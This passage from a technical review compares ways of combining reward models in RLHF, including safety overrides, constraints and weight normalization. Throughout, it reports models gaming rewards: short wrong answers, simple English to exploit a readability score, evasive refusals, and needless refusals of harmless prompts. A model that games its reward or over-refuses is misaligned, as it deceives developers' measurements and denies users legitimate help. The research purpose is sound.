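The minimum did better than the mean on three of Miao and colleagues' four tests but worst of the three rules in both of Fu and Xue's comparisons. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the rules finish in opposite orders in the two studies. The studies used different models, opponents and judges, so it is impossible to tell which difference caused the reversal. Fu and Xue's judge also called 60% to 74% of these comparisons ties, which leaves fewer decisive results for comparing the rules.

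Afrin and Shihab compared the rules directly, including a tuned weighted sum. Five reward models each scored 32 candidate answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems, and for each rule they selected the answer with the highest combined score. They tuned the sum's weights on separate problems to minimize the variance of the combined error.

| Rule | Correct answers selected |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 9 |
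| Mean | 12 |
| Tuned weighted sum | 13 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Penalized mean | 13 |

A correct answer was available for 44 of the problems, so every rule missed most of them. The one-problem difference between the mean and the minimum is far too small to be meaningful. The generator was a very weak model that rarely produced a correct answer, so the test was unlikely to detect a modest advantage. The rules also selected from a fixed set of answers, which puts less pressure on the reward than reinforcement learning does.

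Researchers continue to develop both averaging and the minimum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a proxy carry over to the gold reward when the two are close enough, and uses this to explain why averaging an ensemble reduces hacking. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts the minimum to a method that learns from preference pairs without training a separate reward model.

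Collecting new preferences may help more than changing the rule for combining reward models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the training process four times, usually with eight random seeds. In each round, a gold model labeled fresh responses from the latest policy, and the researchers trained a new reward model on those labels. They then combined the reward models from all the rounds in several ways. The mean did no better overall than the newest reward model alone, and the combinations performed similarly. Both the mean and the minimum improved substantially when the reward models grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters.

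Pooling the preference data from every round and training one reward model on all of it worked best. This can correct errors that an ensemble's members share, because the gold model labels the responses that the previous policy learned to produce by exploiting those errors. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method.

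## Safety and helpfulness: overrides, products and constraints

Reward models for helpfulness and safety, unlike the members of an ensemble, measure different qualities, which often conflict. A thorough answer to a dangerous question may score well for helpfulness and badly for safety, and a refusal does the opposite.

Refusing is also the easiest way to exploit a safety reward. A model can refuse any request without knowing anything about the subject, and the refusal will nearly always look safe. Short guesses were the equivalent exploit in the experiments with brevity. But refusing is sometimes right, so a combined reward must favor refusals only for harmful requests.

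### When a refusal earns the highest reward

Suppose a refusal always scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Let w be the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on helpfulness. If a full answer has helpfulness h and safety s, the weighted sum favors refusing when:

w(1 − s) > (1 − w)(h − 0.1)

The table applies this to three requests with made-up scores. The second is harmless, but its wording makes the safety model suspicious.

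| Request | Answer's helpfulness, safety | Sum favors refusing if | Product for answering | Product for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8, 0.9 | w > 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Sounds dangerous | 0.8, 0.3 | w > 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Harmful | 0.9, 0.05 | w > 0.46 | 0.045 | 0.10 |

The sum gives the right result for all three requests only if w is between 0.46 and 0.50. The product, the minimum and an override with a threshold of 0.15 all do so without tuning.

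This advantage depends on how the helpfulness model scores refusals. If a refusal scored 0.02 instead of 0.1, the harmful answer would earn more than the refusal under the product (0.045 against 0.02), and also under the minimum and the override (0.05 against 0.02). The sum would still work, with w between 0.48 and 0.53. The product, minimum and override work best when some response does well on both rewards. For a harmful request there may be no such response, and the rule then compares responses that each do badly on one reward.

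No combination rule can correct a badly wrong safety score. If the safety model gave the second answer 0.1, no choice of weight would make the sum correct on all three requests, and multiplying the scores would rank refusing higher, 0.10 to 0.08.

### The override in Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open chat models, describes one of the best-known overrides. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness (R_H) and safety (R_S) and combined them as follows:

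R = R_S if the prompt is tagged as a safety prompt or R_S < 0.15, and R = R_H otherwise

The tags mark prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. Helpfulness doesn't count for these prompts, so refusals aren't penalized for looking unhelpful. But the rule then rewards a careful, useful reply over a flat refusal only if the safety model scores the useful reply higher. Meta made this more likely by including 10% helpfulness data in the safety model's training, which improved its accuracy in comparing two safe responses.

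The threshold matters only for untagged prompts. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored that low. The override could therefore often miss an unsafe response to an untagged prompt, which would then receive its full helpfulness score. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe responses but would also remove the helpfulness reward from more harmless ones.

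After applying the rule, Meta converted the scores from probabilities to log-odds and standardized them, partly to balance them against the KL penalty. Neither step changes which response ranks higher.

To see whether safety training made the model less helpful, Meta held the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and varied the safety data from none to about 100,000. The average helpfulness score stayed the same. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of the prompts in the helpfulness test set and a far larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Wrong refusals became more common on both sets as Meta added safety data.

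Meta didn't vary the combination rule, so these results show the effect of the data rather than the override. Its account of the reward design and safety tuning includes no weighted-sum run. The average helpfulness scores are also a proxy, since they came from Meta's own helpfulness model. Llama 2 shows that a model trained with an override can keep needless refusals rare on ordinary prompts, but not that a weighted sum would have done worse.

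### Adding logarithms instead of scores

A product can also be written as a sum. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each reward before adding it to the others:

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, r is the response's score and r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Reward models trained on preference pairs usually assume that σ(r − r_ref) is the probability p that a person would prefer the response to the reference. The transformed reward is therefore log p. For two rewards:

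log p_1 + log p_2 = log(p_1 × p_2)

Adding the transformed rewards ranks responses in the same order as multiplying each response's probabilities of beating the reference on the two qualities. If people judge the qualities independently given the response, this product is the probability that the response beats the reference on both.

The next table shows an example from the paper. The raw scores are log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], which is what r − r_ref represents.

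| Response | p_1 | p_2 | Sum of raw scores | p_1 × p_2 | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 | −0.81 |

The raw sum gives both responses the same reward, because a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 changes the log-odds by as much as a fall from 0.90 to 0.45. The product is 1.8 times as high for the balanced response.

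The transformation also limits how much one reward can compensate for another. A response that matches the helpfulness reference has p = σ(r − r_ref) = 0.5, so log p is −0.69. Since log p can't rise above 0, making that response more helpful can add at most 0.69 to its total reward, and halving the probability for harmlessness cancels that gain. Far below the reference, however, log p is almost equal to r − r_ref, so if a response is very poor on both rewards, they trade off as they would in a plain sum.

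Training on the logarithm of the product differs slightly from training on the product itself, because reinforcement learning maximizes an average. Suppose one model always produces responses with a product of 0.5, and another alternates between 0.99 and 0.1. The second has the higher average product (0.545), but its average logarithm is −1.16, compared with −0.69 for the first. Training on the logarithm therefore penalizes a model's worst responses more heavily. The logarithmic penalty that Beigi and colleagues used to train their Hacker has the same property.

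#### Results against a tuned sum

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO, using helpfulness and harmlessness reward models of 220 million parameters each. Their baseline was the weighted sum wR_help + (1 − w)R_harm. They tried values of w from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the ones that did best on their final evaluation, 0.6 for PPO and 0.5 for best-of-n sampling. They also varied the strength of the KL penalty. Choosing the weight by the final results slightly favors the baseline, so this is a stronger test than most comparisons with a weighted sum.

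The transformed rewards had no weights, but the choice of references has a similar effect, since a lower reference makes a reward level off sooner. For best-of-n sampling, each reference was the median score of the starting model's responses. For PPO, the helpfulness reference was raised to the 75th percentile because the best weighted sum had also favored helpfulness.

The transformed sum did better at every distance from the starting model, although the paper shows this only in plots. It did better even under best-of-n sampling and in lightly trained models, where there was little reward hacking. Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the gain to the product-like combination. The gap widened at larger distances, which they attribute to the limit on very high scores.

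The measure of success favored the transformation because a response counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which is close to what the transformed reward encourages. As in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the model that judged the wins was trained on the same preference data as the training rewards.

A separate count of specific habits is easier to interpret. When trained on the raw harmlessness reward alone, the model began to give similar replies to different questions, often telling users to talk to a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Such replies resemble refusals because they avoid the question and look safe. They were much less common with the transformed reward. The limit on high scores must have caused this improvement, because there was no second reward to combine.

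### Penalizing low safety scores more steeply

The Inada-inspired transformation described earlier also limits compensation by changing individual scores before adding them. Its name comes from conditions that economists place on utility functions, under which extra consumption matters most to those who have least. In their experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied it only to the harmlessness reward. With a threshold of 0, the transformed score is:

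βr if r ≤ 0, and log(1 + r) if r > 0

The logarithm applies when a second parameter, γ, is 1. With γ = 0, positive scores stay as they were.

They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the transformed reward and compared it with one trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. A larger Gemma model judged the comparisons. In the table, the win rate is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that the model trained on the transformed reward won. Ties are given as a share of all comparisons.

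| Setting | Harmlessness wins | Ties | Helpfulness wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, γ = 1 | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| β = 1, γ = 1 | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| β = 2, γ = 0 | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

They recommend the version in the first row, which made the model clearly less harmful and no less helpful. The baseline had learned to exploit both rewards at once. When asked for hot dog toppings, it replied with pleasantries and a smiley face, then added that it was not a doctor and could not give medical advice.

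The comparison was uneven, however. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose β, γ and the threshold with a grid search on validation data, but gave the baseline equal weights without a search. In the third row, γ = 0 and β = 2, so the transformation only doubles negative harmlessness scores. If most scores during training were negative, this would be almost the same as a weighted sum with twice the weight on harmlessness. This version's average win rate across the two qualities was 62.5%, compared with 63.5% for the recommended version. Most of the improvement might therefore have come from giving harmlessness more weight.

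In the second row, the model collapsed into evasive replies, which the researchers call punting, and won only 7% of the decided helpfulness comparisons. This is hard to explain from the formula, because the pressure towards harmlessness is never stronger than in the baseline. With β = 1, negative harmlessness scores are unchanged and gains above zero count for less. The researchers confirmed the punting by reading the responses but don't explain the cause. An unlucky training run is one possibility, since the paper reports uncertainty across test prompts but not across repeated training runs.

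A harmlessness win rate can mislead if it excludes ties. The evasive model won 88% of decided harmlessness comparisons, the highest figure in the table, but 82% of all its comparisons were ties.

### Constraints on the average response

Another approach is to set a limit on harm and maximize helpfulness within it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach to the training of chat models on human feedback. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, which gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

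They first state the goal as a cost of at most 0 for every response. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limit the average cost instead, which turns a rule about each response into a form of weighted sum.

#### Why the multiplier is a weight

Let r be the helpfulness reward, c the cost and d the limit on the average cost. The standard way to solve such a problem introduces a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets the price of exceeding the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the resulting objective as:

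average of [r − λ(c − d)]

Multiplying out gives:

average of (r − λc) + λd

The last term is the same whatever the model does, so it doesn't affect the model's updates. At any given moment, the model is training on r − λc, a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier paper on the same approach, also describes λ as a coefficient that controls the cost's weight.

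The difference from an ordinary weighted sum is that λ changes during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, gives the update as:

log λ_new = log λ_old + α × λ_old × (average cost − d)

Here α is a step size. Suppose λ = 1 and α = 0.1. If the average cost is 2 above the limit, λ rises to 1.22, and if it is 2 below, λ falls to 0.82. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also divides the training loss by 1 + λ, so helpfulness has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and harm a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 the two count equally, and at λ = 9 harm has 90% of the weight.

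A gate on each response generally can't be rewritten this way. For example, a gate might give a response its helpfulness reward if the response's cost is at most 0, and a reward of 0 otherwise.

| Response | r | c | Gate | r − λc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 10 | −1 | 10 | 10 + λ |
| Refusal | 1 | −4 | 1 | 1 + 4λ |
| Harmful and very helpful | 20 | 1 | 0 | 20 − λ |

The gate ranks the safe, helpful response first. The weighted sum ranks it above the harmful response only if λ is greater than 5, and above the refusal only if λ is less than 3. No value of λ meets both conditions, and changing λ during training doesn't help, since each update still uses a single value.

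The example also shows how a constraint on average cost can encourage refusals. Under r − λc, a lower cost always earns more when λ is above zero, and refusals usually have the lowest cost. The gate gives no extra reward for being safer than required.

The conflict disappears if the cost is a yes-or-no judgment and helpfulness is between 0 and 1. With any λ above 1, the sum then ranks every harmless response above every harmful one, as a gate would. But the sum still ranks harmful responses by helpfulness, while the gate gives them all the same reward.

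An average also lets safe responses to some prompts offset harmful responses to others. If 90 responses have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of 0 even though a tenth of the responses are seriously harmful. A stricter limit on the average makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

#### Comparison with fixed weights

Dai, Pan and colleagues compared their method, which adjusts the weight ν, with the fixed sum r − νc at seven weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and used GPT-4 to compare the trained models with the original. Weights of 5 or more improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than the adjusted weight. The paper plots these win rates but doesn't give the exact figures.

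This was a serious attempt to tune the baseline, so the result is somewhat surprising. With a KL penalty, convex optimization theory guarantees that if some policy keeps the average cost below the limit, there is a fixed weight whose best policy is also the best policy under the constraint. An adjusted weight therefore shouldn't beat the best fixed one if both runs reach their optimum.

Several things could explain the gap. The best weight may lie between the tested values of 1, 2 and 5, which are fairly far apart. Real training also stops short of the optimum, so the order in which the model learns can matter. Dai, Pan and colleagues report that λ shrinks once the model meets the limit, which shifts later training towards helpfulness, whereas a fixed weight keeps pushing for lower cost throughout. But adjustment can come too late, as in the Lagrangian runs on mathematics, where the model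 never recovered from guessing.

Over three rounds of training with this method, the share of responses that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model's Elo ratings, which are chess-style scores based on wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These results don't isolate the effect of the constraint, because each round also used newly collected preference data and new reward and cost models, and the second and third rounds added prompts from people who had tried to make the model misbehave.

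The cost model, which also mattered, learned both from comparisons between responses and from labels that marked each response as safe or unsafe. The labels place the boundary between safe and unsafe at a cost of 0, so the average cost of a language model's responses can show whether it is safe enough. Replacing the cost model with the output of an ordinary safety classifier made the method much less effective at reducing harm.

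Later methods change the constraint or how it is enforced. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several of them:

- HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence.
- RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs, which addresses the problem of a few very harmful responses hidden in a good average.
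- SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates a response.

### Limiting how high a reward can go

Constraints can also limit a reward that the developer wants to increase. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed constrained PPO, which is meant to keep each reward below the point where further gains stop reflecting real quality. The method resembles early stopping, except that training can continue on the other rewards after one reaches its limit.

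An upper limit on the average reward uses the same algebra as a limit on cost. If training maximizes a reward r subject to this limit, with a multiplier μ, the weight on r becomes 1 − μ. The weight shrinks when the average exceeds the limit, and if it becomes negative, training pushes the reward back down.

The limit, the point where a reward stops being useful, is hard to find. Wang and colleagues point out that locating it requires some ground-truth measurements. Once training starts, the constraint depends only on the proxy.

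*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this method with an 8-billion-parameter gold model trained on 57,000 preference pairs. The gold model labeled 30,000 examples for three proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B. Constrained PPO kept the proxy reward close to its limit, but the gold score continued to change.

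This can happen because many different policies have the same average proxy reward. A model can move from good responses to ones that the proxy overrates without changing that average. The researchers conclude that a limit on the proxy may not be enough to show when overoptimization begins, and they found that the multiplier contributed to instability. Their experiment used one reward at a time, so it tests the limit but not the method's ability to balance several rewards.

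Their own method, BSPO, uses an override instead. They train the reward model to predict both a score and which tokens could plausibly come next in its training data. If the policy chooses a token outside that set, BSPO assigns the choice the lowest possible value. Otherwise, it leaves the value unchanged. This is in effect a hard gate on individual tokens, similar in purpose to the similarity gate used in molecular design.

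The gate targets responses on which the proxy is less reliable. For responses containing only supported tokens, the proxy and the gold model agreed 75.9% of the time on whether the response was better than the starting model's. Agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance, for responses containing unsupported tokens.

BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three proxies. It also avoided overoptimization at larger KL distances than runs with additive KL penalties of several strengths. However, the KL penalty discourages every departure from the starting model, while BSPO discourages only departures from the reward model's training data. A fairer test would compare the override with subtracting a fixed penalty for each unsupported token, but the study doesn't report one. The results support using information about where the proxy is reliable, but they don't show that an override is the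 best way to use it.

### Training a model that has a safety filter

Many deployed chat models have a gate outside the training reward. A separate classifier checks each reply and replaces it with a refusal if the probability that it is unsafe exceeds a cutoff. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that the usual training method for such systems, which rewards the model for passing the classifier, tends to produce replies just on the safe side of the cutoff. The classifier makes most of its mistakes near the cutoff, blocking harmless replies and passing harmful ones.

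The same argument applies to an override like Llama 2's. For untagged prompts, raising the safety score from 0.16 to 0.9 adds nothing to the reward, so training doesn't push the model further above the threshold unless doing so also increases helpfulness.

Ball and Haupt instead reward distance from the cutoff. With u as the helpfulness reward and t as the classifier's estimate that a reply is unsafe, their reward is:

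R = u + |t − 0.5|

In this equal-weight sum, a reply that is almost certainly unsafe earns the same safety term as one that is almost certainly safe, because the filter will block the unsafe reply. The reasoning is that a developer who has chosen the cutoff well is indifferent there between showing a reply and blocking it. Showing becomes better as t falls and blocking becomes better as t rises, so the system does worst at the cutoff.

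Researchers trained four models with GRPO on 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks (attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safety training), 880 openly harmful requests and 3,000 ordinary instructions. GPT-4.1 judged the output after filtering. A blocked reply received the lowest helpfulness score and the best harmlessness score.

| Model | Change in helpfulness | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
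|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.13 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.03 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell in every case. The gains in helpfulness for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B were statistically significant, but the loss for Qwen2.5-14B was not. A weighted sum can therefore reduce harm with little loss of helpfulness when a filter enforces the actual limit. But these averages cover all three kinds of prompt, and only 38% of the prompts were ordinary instructions, so the averages could partly hide an increase in needless refusals.

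The main comparison, with the untrained models behind the same filter, doesn't show whether the new reward is better than a reward for passing the filter, or whether another weight on the safety term would have worked better. The results also apply only while the filter is in place. For a harmful request, a detailed harmful answer with t = 0.99 and a refusal with t = 0.01 both earn 0.49 from the safety term, so the one with the higher helpfulness reward scores higher overall. If a developer removed the filter, the model could be more dangerous than one trained to refuse.

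## Tuning and normalizing the weighted sum

Two of the safety studies tried a range of weights for the weighted sum. Most of the other experiments used only one set, so the gates' advantage could come partly from a weak baseline. Several recent papers try to improve the sum, and their results help show how much of that advantage would remain against a stronger baseline.

### What a fair comparison requires

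A fair test needs a sweep of weights. The ratio between the rewards' weights matters, so it makes sense to space the values tried by a constant factor, such as 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. The rewards also need comparable scales. If one reward runs from 0 to 1 and another from −3 to 3, equal weights give the second far more influence.

The gate and the weighted sum should get the same amount of tuning. Suppose the two are equally good, and chance moves each run's score by a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers report the best of nine gated runs and a single run of the sum, the gate will lead by about 3 points on average. Choosing the settings on validation problems and reporting scores on separate test problems removes much of this bias.

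Several random seeds are necessary for the same reason. The difference between two equally good methods has a standard deviation of 2.8 points with one run each and 1.3 points with five runs each.

A comparison of a gate with a weighted sum should report both rewards. If the gate raises accuracy by letting responses grow longer, a weighted sum with a smaller weight on brevity might have done the same.

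### Lowering the weight on length

The most direct test of smaller weights comes from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on competition mathematics for 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem. A correct answer earned 1. A response of at most 4,000 tokens earned a length reward with a weight w of 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. For each weight, they trained one model on the plain sum and another on a version that paid the length reward only for correct answers:

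sum: R = R_P + wR_A

gate: R = R_P + wR_P R_A

They repeated all eight runs with their own training method, GDPO. It standardizes each reward separately within the group, multiplies the results by the weights and adds them. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch.

This order stops the weights from canceling. If all 16 responses to a problem are wrong and one is short, GRPO gives the short response an advantage of √15, or 3.87, whatever the weight. GDPO with a weight of 0.25 gives it 0.97 before the batch step, while a lone correct answer among responses of acceptable length gets 3.87. The batch step rescales both equally, so the correct answer's advantage remains four times as large.

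Each cell in the next table gives accuracy on AIME, then the share of responses over the 4,000-token limit. Before training, the model scored 55.4%, and 85.6% of its responses were over the limit.

| Length weight | GRPO, sum | GRPO, gate | GDPO, sum | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
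| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

Under GRPO, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 raised the weighted sum's accuracy by 3.1 points. This matched the accuracy of the gate with a weight of 1, but only 4.9% of the sum's responses exceeded the length limit, compared with 29.2% of the gate's. The best gated run was 3.5 points more accurate than either, but about half of its responses were too long.

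AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 3 points is about one problem. The average over five mathematics benchmarks is steadier.

| Length weight | GRPO, sum | GRPO, gate | GDPO, sum | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3 / 0.9 | 68.3 / 10.7 | 68.8 / 0.2 | 70.4 / 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 67.8 / 1.0 | 70.0 / 14.6 | 68.7 / 0.5 | 70.4 / 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 68.7 / 0.9 | 70.4 / 17.1 | 68.6 / 0.5 | 70.8 / 12.3 |
| 0.25 | 68.8 / 2.1 | 70.6 / 20.2 | 69.3 / 1.6 | 71.2 / 13.8 |

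Reducing the weight helped the weighted sum less here. The best gated reward beat the best weighted sum by 1.8 points under GRPO and 1.9 under GDPO. With a weight of 1, however, gating did not improve average accuracy under GRPO and produced more long responses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the looser limit did not meaningfully improve accuracy under GRPO. GDPO did better with the same gated reward, raising accuracy by 2.1 points and cutting violations by more than half.

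The average share of responses over the length limit was also at most 2.1% with the sums and at least 4.9% with the gates. A sum with a weight of 0.1 or 0.03 might have allowed as many long responses as the gates did and matched their accuracy, but the lowest weight tested was 0.25. Liu and colleagues repeated their tool-calling runs five times but mention no repeats for mathematics, and they did not train a model on correctness alone.

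None of these sums made the model stop solving problems, unlike the sums in the earlier brevity experiments, probably because the length limits differed. The earlier experiments rewarded responses under 200 tokens, which leaves little room for working through a problem. Here the limit was 4,000 tokens, and 74% of the model's responses on the MATH benchmark were already under it before training. The sweep therefore shows how weights matter when the rewards conflict only mildly. In the harsher setting, Li and colleagues found that smaller weights only delayed the failure.

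GDPO also beat GRPO on AIME with two other models. With equal weights and no gate, GDPO reached 29.4% accuracy on a 1.5B model, compared with 23.1% for GRPO, and 56.9% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 54.6%.

### When one reward varies more than another

Weights can also be a poor guide to each reward's influence when the rewards have different spreads. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in translation. It rewarded accuracy, using a learned measure called BLEURT, and readability, using a formula that favors easy words. In its English-to-Japanese data, accuracy scores vary much less between sentences than readability scores do.

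Suppose accuracy scores average 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and readability scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20. One translation scores 0.75 for accuracy and 0.50 for readability, and another scores 0.59 and 0.90. Each translation is one standard deviation above average on one reward and one below on the other, but an equally weighted sum favors the more readable one, 1.49 to 1.25.

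Ichihara and colleagues measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. For two rewards with standard deviations σ_1 and σ_2 and correlation ρ, their first theorem gives the influence of reward 1 under GRPO as:

(σ_1 + ρσ_2) / √(σ_1² + σ_2² + 2ρσ_1σ_2)

MO-GRPO divides each reward by its standard deviation before adding them, which is the first step of GDPO without weights. Each of the two rewards then has an influence of √[(1 + ρ)/2]. The table applies these formulas to the example.

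| Correlation between rewards | GRPO, accuracy | GRPO, readability | MO-GRPO, each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| −0.3 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| −0.5 | −0.11 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

In the last row, accuracy has a negative influence, which means that more accurate translations get lower advantages on average. Training therefore makes the model less accurate, even though accuracy has the same weight as readability. This happens whenever ρ is below −σ_1/σ_2, which is −0.4 here. Dr.GRPO has the same problem, because dividing every advantage in a group by the same number doesn't change these correlations.

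The researchers trained three models with about 3 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini compare their translations with those of the untrained models. The table shows win rates, where 50% means no improvement.

| Target language and model | GRPO | Dr.GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen2.5 | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Japanese, Llama-3.2 | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
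| Chinese, Qwen2.5 | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Chinese, Llama-3.2 | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

Under GRPO, Llama learned to exploit the readability formula by answering in simple English, which contains no difficult Japanese words and scored 0.99. When the target language was Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

MO-GRPO won in all five rows, but changes in the two rewards don't explain the Japanese result for Qwen2.5. The judge preferred the trained model 88.8% of the time, although the model's accuracy score hadn't changed and its readability score had risen by only 0.01.

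When the researchers repaired the flawed readability reward by adding a large penalty for any output that wasn't in Chinese, GRPO's win rate with Llama rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% for MO-GRPO with the same penalty. The penalty is a kind of override, so this is also evidence that a rule aimed at one known exploit can fix a plain weighted sum.

In another test, Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from older translation data, and kept them fixed during training. Dividing by a fixed standard deviation is the same as choosing a fixed weight. In the example above, accuracy would get 2.5 times the weight of readability. They saw no reward hacking with this fixed sum, which did only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group, but warn that the right scale varies between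 kinds of text. They did not compare MO-GRPO with weights chosen by a sweep.

Tool-calling runs by Liu and colleagues show that mismatched reward scales can cause serious problems without standardization. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, while the format reward was 0 or 1. Qwen2.5-1.5B used the right format 76% of the time with GRPO, but an average of 0% over five runs without the division by the standard deviation. This is probably because the division gives format full weight in groups where correctness scores are tied. The same effect rewards short wrong guesses in mathematics, but it was useful here because the developer wanted the right format. So using a small weight without standardization, an obvious alternative to a gate, could also leave the auxiliary reward with no effect.

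Equal influence isn't always the right goal. When Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favors long responses with a reward for matching a reference length, MO-GRPO left both scores almost where they started. They regard this as the best outcome for conflicting rewards, but it also means the model learned little. For correctness and brevity, a developer wants unequal influence, and in the experiments by Li and colleagues MO-GRPO failed much as the equal sum did. The main problem was that the brevity reward was easier to earn, not that the scales were mismatched, since both rewards were 0 or 1.

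### Weights that change during training

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) propose AMRP, which reduces the weight of an easier reward as the model masters it. They first trained Qwen3-4B on an equally weighted sum of rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three points.

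AMRP gives each reward a weight proportional to S × V × P, with the weights scaled to average 1:

S = log(1 + exp[5 × (average of all the rewards − this reward's average)])

V = 1 + (this reward's standard deviation / its average)

P = log(1 + exp[−5 × this reward's recent change])

S is large for a reward that lags behind the others, V for one that varies widely, and P for one that has stopped improving. Suppose there are three yes-or-no rewards, accuracy averages 0.1, format and length each average 0.95, and none is changing. The formulas then give accuracy a weight of 2.87 and the other two 0.07 each. A wrong answer with perfect format and length earns 0.13, while a correct answer that fails on both earns 2.87.

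At any moment, this is still a weighted sum, but with a ratio of about 43 to 1. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, where the untrained model scored 55.9%. DRBO is an earlier method with two versions, one favoring the rewards with the lowest scores and the other favoring those improving fastest.

| Weights | GRPO | GDPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 37.5% | 52.5% | 54.3% |
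| DRBO, lowest scores | 43.5% | 43.0% | 55.7% |
| DRBO, fastest improvement | 51.2% | 51.4% | 49.6% |
| AMRP | 60.7% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

AMRP's lead over equal weights was 23 points under GRPO but only 5 under GDPO and 3 under PPO. Changing the training algorithm while keeping the equal sum recovered about two-thirds of the difference. This is further evidence that GRPO's standardization causes much of the damage that researchers attribute to weighted sums.

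Yuan and colleagues also trained with fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. Accuracy under GRPO rose from 37.5% to 45.9%, still well below AMRP. But these weights favor accuracy only mildly. A wrong answer that satisfies both auxiliary rewards scores 1.5, the same as a correct answer that satisfies neither. Fixed weights of 2.8 for accuracy and 0.1 each for format and length would have been a much harder baseline to beat.

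AMRP improved accuracy, but only 70% of its responses had the right format, compared with 94% under the equal sum. Tuning may have helped AMRP too. Its average accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7% across the settings that Yuan and colleagues tried, and the main result is the highest of these. At the low end, AMRP did no better than equal weights under PPO.

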